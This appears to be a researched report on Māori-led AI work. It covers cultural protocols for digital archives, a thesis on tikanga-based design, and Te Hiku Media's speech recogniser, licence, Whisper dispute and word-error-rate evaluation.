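The Ātea team sought guidance on tikanga from Tā (Sir) Pou Temara, a tohunga, or expert in ceremony and traditional knowledge. After more than ten one-to-one wānanga, Temara had composed three karakia, or ritual incantations. The first is for preparing and clearing the digital pathway, the second for when people build the technology, and the third for when they interact with the knowledge it contains. All three are based on the phrase *Haere pai atu hoki pai mai*, a reminder to go safely into the digital world and return safely.

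Data rules normally protect knowledge from its users, but Temara's protocols are also meant to keep the users safe. The karakia would make a team stop at each stage and think about what it was about to do. They don't determine who may open a file, so a hapū would still need access controls.

Temara also changed the team's view of digital replicas. They had been considering the downsides of making a digital twin of him until he talked about his grandchildren speaking with an avatar. Unlike a dead elder whose voice somebody wants to imitate, Temara can consent to a replica of himself.

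In February 2025 the team was still finalising the framework with Temara for others to use, so there was no evidence of how well it worked outside the project.

### The Nukutere model

In his doctoral thesis, *Whānau identification of mātauranga and tikanga Māori through the engagement and interaction*, Hudson (2024) tried to develop AI design from tikanga, starting with his own extended family. Whaanga supervised the thesis, and Tikanga in Technology helped fund it. Hudson worked with descendants of Patumoana and Raikete Amoamo. These descendants belong to the iwi Te Whakatōhea, and many live far from its land. Māori data scientists and other experts also took part.

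From online wānanga, interviews, observation and published research, Hudson identified 21 elements of Māori knowledge and tikanga that the family linked to success. He grouped them into five factors:

- *Whakapono* (integrity): keeping a shared vision and goals in view helps Māori stay in control.
- *Moemoeā* (vision): Māori need cultural and structural mechanisms to achieve their aspirations.
- *Āhurutanga* (comfort): cultural wellbeing depends on affirming Māori knowledge, tikanga and language.
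- *Whanaungatanga* (connections): genealogical ties to ancestors, relatives and land are fundamental.
- *Koha* (change): lively and successful experiences for Māori help bring about transformation.

Some passages of the thesis refer to six factors, as does Hudson's summary on the University of Waikato website, but both list only five.

Nobody appears to have built an algorithm from the model. Hudson says the factors could be incorporated into future systems, although Whaanga and colleagues write that they "inform a culturally sensitive algorithm", which sounds as if one already exists. Eastern Bay App's *PhD blends Te Whakatōhea knowledge with technology*, a June 2025 article about Hudson's doctorate, does not mention a working system.

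A lot of work remains before an engineer could use the model, because its factors are values and software requires measurable quantities. For example, the designer of an app that recommends recordings to a scattered family might apply *whanaungatanga* by ranking a great-aunt's interview above a popular song, then checking whether relatives contacted each other more often. The family would have to agree that this was a fair measure of connection. Hudson has done much of the understanding and imagining, two of the program's six phases, but the formalizing is still to come.

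Hudson also credits the model with keeping the dispersed family in contact, although the online wānanga seem a more likely cause. He is more cautious about whether the findings apply elsewhere and calls for case studies with other families.

### The Catalyst project and later work

The Aotearoa pod of Abundant Intelligences is continuing this work with its NZ$1 million Catalyst grant from MBIE. In the 2024 conference paper *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues planned to develop ways of applying AI tools with an Indigenous worldview to Māori data, and of assessing the results.

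The pod's early activity was mostly meetings. In November 2024 it hosted about 60 people from the wider program, who travelled from Waitangi in the north to Wellington, and a smaller group went on to Bluff. About 90 people attended a panel at Waipapa marae in Kāwhia on what AI is and whether to use it. Earlier that year, Anderson spoke about AI at six poukai, gatherings of the Māori King movement, most with more than 500 people. Few AI projects reach that many people in person, but Whaanga and colleagues recorded attendance but not what the audiences thought.

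Later news is mostly about training and careers. Hudson became a research fellow at Massey. Two contributors to the project, Temara and the education scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith, are at Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, a Māori tertiary institution in Whakatāne. Its *Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa* page lists only one activity, an event from November 2024, but in February 2026 the institution launched a $30,000 scholarship for Māori AI research (Awanuiārangi, 2026). None of these accounts describes software from the Catalyst project or gives an update on the Maniapoto archive.

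## What Māori speech recognition has measured

Te Hiku Media, the iwi broadcaster in Kaitaia, is a partner in Abundant Intelligences. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, and chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, are on the program's research team. But Te Hiku's speech technology is older than the program and has other funders. Te Hiku Media (2022) reports in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* that the government's Ka Hao Fund funded the first project, Kōrero Māori, in 2018, and that MBIE funded its successor, Papa Reo, in 2019. Mahelona (2022) adds in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that a treaty claim over 4G radio spectrum paid for speech recognition research. Unlike the archive projects, this work has produced published error rates.

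### How Te Hiku gathers and checks recordings

Te Hiku has been recording native speakers since it went on air in 1990, often by interviewing elders. In May 2013 elders met at a local marae and confirmed its mission of spreading the Māori spoken in the far north. By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing them by hand was slow, so it decided to build a speech recogniser.

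A recogniser learns from audio paired with transcripts, so Te Hiku asked the public to record short phrases. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, 2,500 volunteers contributed more than 300 labelled hours in ten days. NVIDIA supplies software that Te Hiku uses, so it has an interest in the story. By 2022 the collection had grown to 505 hours. Staff had reviewed 148 of those hours and rated 17 percent of the recordings poor, for reasons such as mispronunciation.

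Te Hiku takes more care with its archive, where one person transcribes each recording and a senior language expert reviews the transcript. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) explain that specialists can also remove offensive material and withhold restricted knowledge before training, while this is still easy to do.

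Consent is clearest in Rongo, Te Hiku's pronunciation app. The app processes a learner's voice on the phone, and Te Hiku receives nothing unless the learner chooses to share. Learners who share agree to terms in which, as Te Hiku Media puts it, "you assign us as the kaitiaki [guardian] of the data that you share". Te Hiku may use the recordings to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

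Elders who gave radio interviews in the 1990s had no such choice. For their recordings, Te Hiku relies on collective rather than individual consent, based on its ties to their families and the mission that elders confirmed in 2013.

### The Kaitiakitanga Licence

Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of its recordings rather than their owner, and wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence to put this into practice. Each tool has its own version. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers an online service that other developers can connect to their software, for example to transcribe Māori speech. Its central term is that "the kaitiakitanga of all data processed remains with the respective kaitiaki" who submitted it. If a hapū submits a tape for transcription, the hapū remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use the tape to improve the service.

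Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the uses that this version prohibits:

- surveillance and tracking;
- building Māori corpora (collections of text or speech);
- mining Māori data;
- anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription website, also prohibits using the site to "build Māori data sets and natural language processing models". Taken literally, this would stop another iwi from using Kaituhi transcripts to train a recogniser for its own dialect without Te Hiku's agreement.

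Te Hiku does not publish everything because, it says, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so open access would mainly help companies that are already rich. In his 2022 talk, Mahelona compared the museums that took artefacts in the 18th century with people who now "take data and put it in Common Voice", Mozilla's open collection of speech.

Te Hiku benefited from openness when it built its first model on Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech software. Its archive is a different case because the elders recorded there did not choose to publish their voices the way Mozilla's programmers chose to publish their code. Te Hiku also shares selectively, and in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) it promises to put requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters first.

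### Whom the licence binds

According to Kukutai, anyone who wants access to the Papa Reo service must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the prohibited purposes. The licence therefore works mainly as a contract.

Suppose a transcription company signs the agreement, runs 200 hours of Māori podcasts through the service and sells the transcripts to an AI laboratory. If Te Hiku finds out, it can cut off the company's access and sue for breach of contract. The laboratory signed nothing, so Te Hiku would have a much weaker claim against it. Copyright would help only if Te Hiku held rights in the podcasts, and even then some uses would need no permission. Creative Commons licences, the best-known open licences, likewise do not apply to uses that a copyright exception allows.

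A court might also struggle to apply the broadest prohibition, because people can disagree about what Māori data sovereignty principles require. Neither Kukutai nor Te Hiku describes anyone enforcing the licence. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, so communities themselves may be the best defence.

Te Hiku's most dependable protection is probably its physical control of its training data and models. It keeps both private, so customers receive transcripts but never the recogniser. Like possession under OCAP, this works even against someone who would ignore a contract.

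### The dispute over Whisper

None of this protects recordings already copied from the web. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of online audio. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reported that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is about 0.2 percent of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had for its first model.

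In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that a single model for many languages was groundbreaking, but objected to how OpenAI had obtained the data. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they asked where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make and release a derived work.

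According to a summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku also fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on its own Māori and New Zealand English recordings. The error rate fell significantly and the transcripts gained punctuation, but Te Hiku still refused to use the model in production. This suggests that Whisper could be useful for Māori and that Te Hiku refused it for ethical reasons. Someone who only wants to subtitle an interview with their grandmother might reasonably choose differently.

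OpenAI did not respond when Chandran asked for comment. The fullest reply came from outside the company, in a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face titled *Māori language governance & removal*. There, mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without Māori. Sanchit Gandhi answered that only OpenAI had the training data, so only OpenAI could retrain the model. As a workaround, he suggested that users block the Māori language label, which Whisper would otherwise be able to predict before it generates text. This hides what the model learned without removing it, and every user would have to do it separately. Mahelona replied that Te Hiku was not asking for the data, but wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it.

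Without that information, Te Hiku can't tell whether its own broadcasts are among the 1,381 hours, so it would struggle to begin a copyright claim. Retraining Whisper would also not recall the copies already in circulation. One developer has used a small version of Whisper to make *Whisper Small Maori*, and anyone else can do the same.

Te Hiku can make future copying harder by keeping recordings off sites such as YouTube. It built its own platform, Whare Kōrero, partly for this reason, and about 20 Māori radio stations now use it. Jones told Chandran that Te Hiku had also turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

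### What word error rate counts

Engineers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare the transcript with what the speaker actually said and count three kinds of mistake: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). They then divide the total by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

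In one invented example, the speaker says the seven-word sentence *Kei te whakarongo ia ki te waiata*, "She is listening to the song", and the recogniser splits one word in two.

| Spoken | Kei | te | whakarongo | – | ia | ki | te | waiata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Kei | te | haka | rongo | ia | ki | te | waiata |
| Error | | | substitution | insertion | | | | |

Two errors in seven words give an error rate of 29 percent. People often subtract the error rate from 100 and call the result accuracy, which here is 71 percent.

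The error rate counts all mistakes equally. In Māori, *keke* means cake and *kēkē* means armpit, but confusing them counts as one error, the same as a slip no reader would notice. So Te Hiku's language specialists also read the transcripts, and they sometimes find that a model with a better score has produced worse Māori.

### The model that misread the north

Leoni and colleagues describe how Te Hiku's recogniser developed up to early 2024. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate on Te Hiku's own test recordings fell from 27 percent to 10 percent. Te Hiku also replaced DeepSpeech with a newer design called Conformer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

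One version of the recogniser lost text whenever a second person began to speak. To fix this, the team built a one-hour test from radio news, where presenters and interviewees alternate, and trained a new model on clips that joined different voices. The new model handled changes of speaker better, and its overall error rate was lower.

Language specialists then read the new model's transcripts and found errors. Most Māori speakers pronounce "wh" roughly as an English *f*, but many native speakers in the far north pronounce it as *h*. They say "hakarongo" but write *whakarongo*. Earlier models had handled this pronunciation, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which is meaningless. It had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two short words that can start a sentence.

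Te Hiku held back a model despite its better score because the model mistranscribed the speech of the five iwi Te Hiku belongs to. Te Hiku was willing to release a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical in the sentences concerned.

The team suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English it had added to improve bilingual transcription. Words such as "happy" could have taught the model to write every *h* sound as the letter "h". To restore the balance, engineers added about 90 hours of regionally varied volunteer recordings and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between Māori and English. The problem went away and the overall error rate fell again.

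The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it separately, for example by removing the English and retraining. It also made both additions together, so their separate effects are unknown. The decision itself is much less in doubt. People who knew the dialect found a fault that didn't show in the overall score, and they had the authority to stop the release.

### Whose speech is in the test

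An error rate also depends on the recordings in the test. Many laboratories use FLEURS, a collection of recordings of people reading translated Wikipedia sentences in about a hundred languages. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) assessed the Māori part as one would a student's work and found it poor. The translator had used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight, for the "heavy" in "heavy traffic". Two of the four speakers had poor pronunciation.

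Te Hiku made its own test, Te Taumata, mostly from interviews and community meetings.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |

Te Taumata has separate parts for different kinds of speaker. Te Hiku gives most weight to four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. As its model got better at transcribing them, it got slightly worse at transcribing younger first-language speakers and bilingual conversation. Te Hiku accepted the loss because restoring the native sound was the community's priority. The model also got worse on FLEURS, so a laboratory that used only FLEURS would have concluded that the model was getting worse overall.

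Te Taumata tests models on elders' speech, but Te Hiku expects younger speakers and learners to be the most likely users. Duncan and colleagues also acknowledge that the test favours the far north's variety of Māori, and four elders are a small sample. They use Te Taumata to compare their models with Whisper, but the test suits Te Hiku's models by design, and outsiders can't rerun the comparison because the recordings are private.

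Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters (adjustable numerical settings), while the largest Whisper model has 1.55 billion. A smaller model generally needs less computing power, so a community can more easily run it on its own machines.

### Reconciling the press figures

Press accounts usually give Te Hiku's accuracy as 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for bilingual speech, figures that NVIDIA published. If accuracy means 100 minus the word error rate, the error rates are 8 and 18 percent. The first is close to the 10 percent that Leoni and colleagues report, and a different model version or set of test recordings could easily explain the gap. Scoop (2024) applied the 92 percent figure to transcription, pronunciation feedback and synthetic speech. Each task needs its own test, so the figure can be relied on only for transcription.

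The hours in different accounts measure different things:

| Hours | What they are |
|---|---|
| More than 300 | Labelled recordings from the ten-day public campaign |
| About 400 | Training data for the first model |
| 505 | Kōrero Māori recordings by 2022 |
| About 1,000 | Native speakers in the archive |
| 3,500 | Broadcast audio since November 2014, partly labelled |
| About 5,000 | Training data for the later model |

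The 1,000-hour archive is therefore consistent with the 5,000 hours of training data. Leoni and colleagues don't break down the 5,000 hours, but that total probably includes much of the English and synthetic speech.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) still gave 92 and 82 percent for Te Hiku, so the public figures are at least two years old. General models have improved a great deal in that time, and the older comparisons with Whisper may no longer hold. Newer evidence on how well they recognise Māori speech is weak. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* advertises an error rate of 3.1 percent on FLEURS without making clear that the figure is for Māori. Even if it is, FLEURS is the test that Duncan and colleagues found so poor.

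The main new Māori result is for a synthetic voice. Te Taka Keegan, who co-led Ātea's archive software, built it at the University of Waikato with a master's student, Kingsley Eng, partly with money that Google gave without conditions. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be the voice and recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. The system's word error rate was 6.78 percent, but for a synthetic voice this measures how intelligible the speech is, so it isn't comparable with Te Hiku's figures. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were right 65 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give.

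The voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective. He hasn't released it publicly and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing power, after which someone else will have to provide them.

In North America, Michael Running Wolf's First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) program is building speech recognisers for Indigenous languages. IEEE Spectrum describes this aim but gives no error rates. Te Hiku's numbers would be a poor benchmark for many of these languages, because a single long word can express what takes a sentence in English. If a recogniser gets one letter wrong in a 20-letter word, its word error rate for that word is 100 percent, but its letter error rate is 5 percent.

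FLAIR also works in a different legal setting. Running Wolf told Chandran that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them. He suggested an Indigenous data cooperative that could pay communities for their data.

### Community control and everyday use

Te Hiku's results show that a tribal broadcaster can build a useful recogniser from data it has permission to use. This weakens the argument that developers have to scrape the web to support a small language. The results don't show that community control makes a model more accurate, because nobody has trained the same design on equal amounts of permitted and scraped Māori speech. They also don't show that the licence works, because a model's error rate doesn't measure whether users follow the terms.

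The University of Auckland announced in *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) that its Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound was working with Te Hiku on automatic transcription. Error rates from that archive would show how well the recogniser transcribes recordings that Te Hiku didn't make. Searchable recordings could be especially useful to far-north families, because 84 percent of the five iwi's members live outside the region.

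These measurements don't show whether the technology gets more people speaking Māori. Moselen (2024), in *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Early Te Reo Māori*, found that only a small proportion of Māori adults speak the language fluently at home with their children, and links this to language trauma, structural barriers and the low value society places on te reo. A better transcript doesn't remove these obstacles, and Mahelona himself calls speech recognition "just a tool" in IRL's *Lend Me Your Voice*. A direct test would follow families who use Rongo and similar families who don't, and compare how much Māori each group speaks at home a year later.
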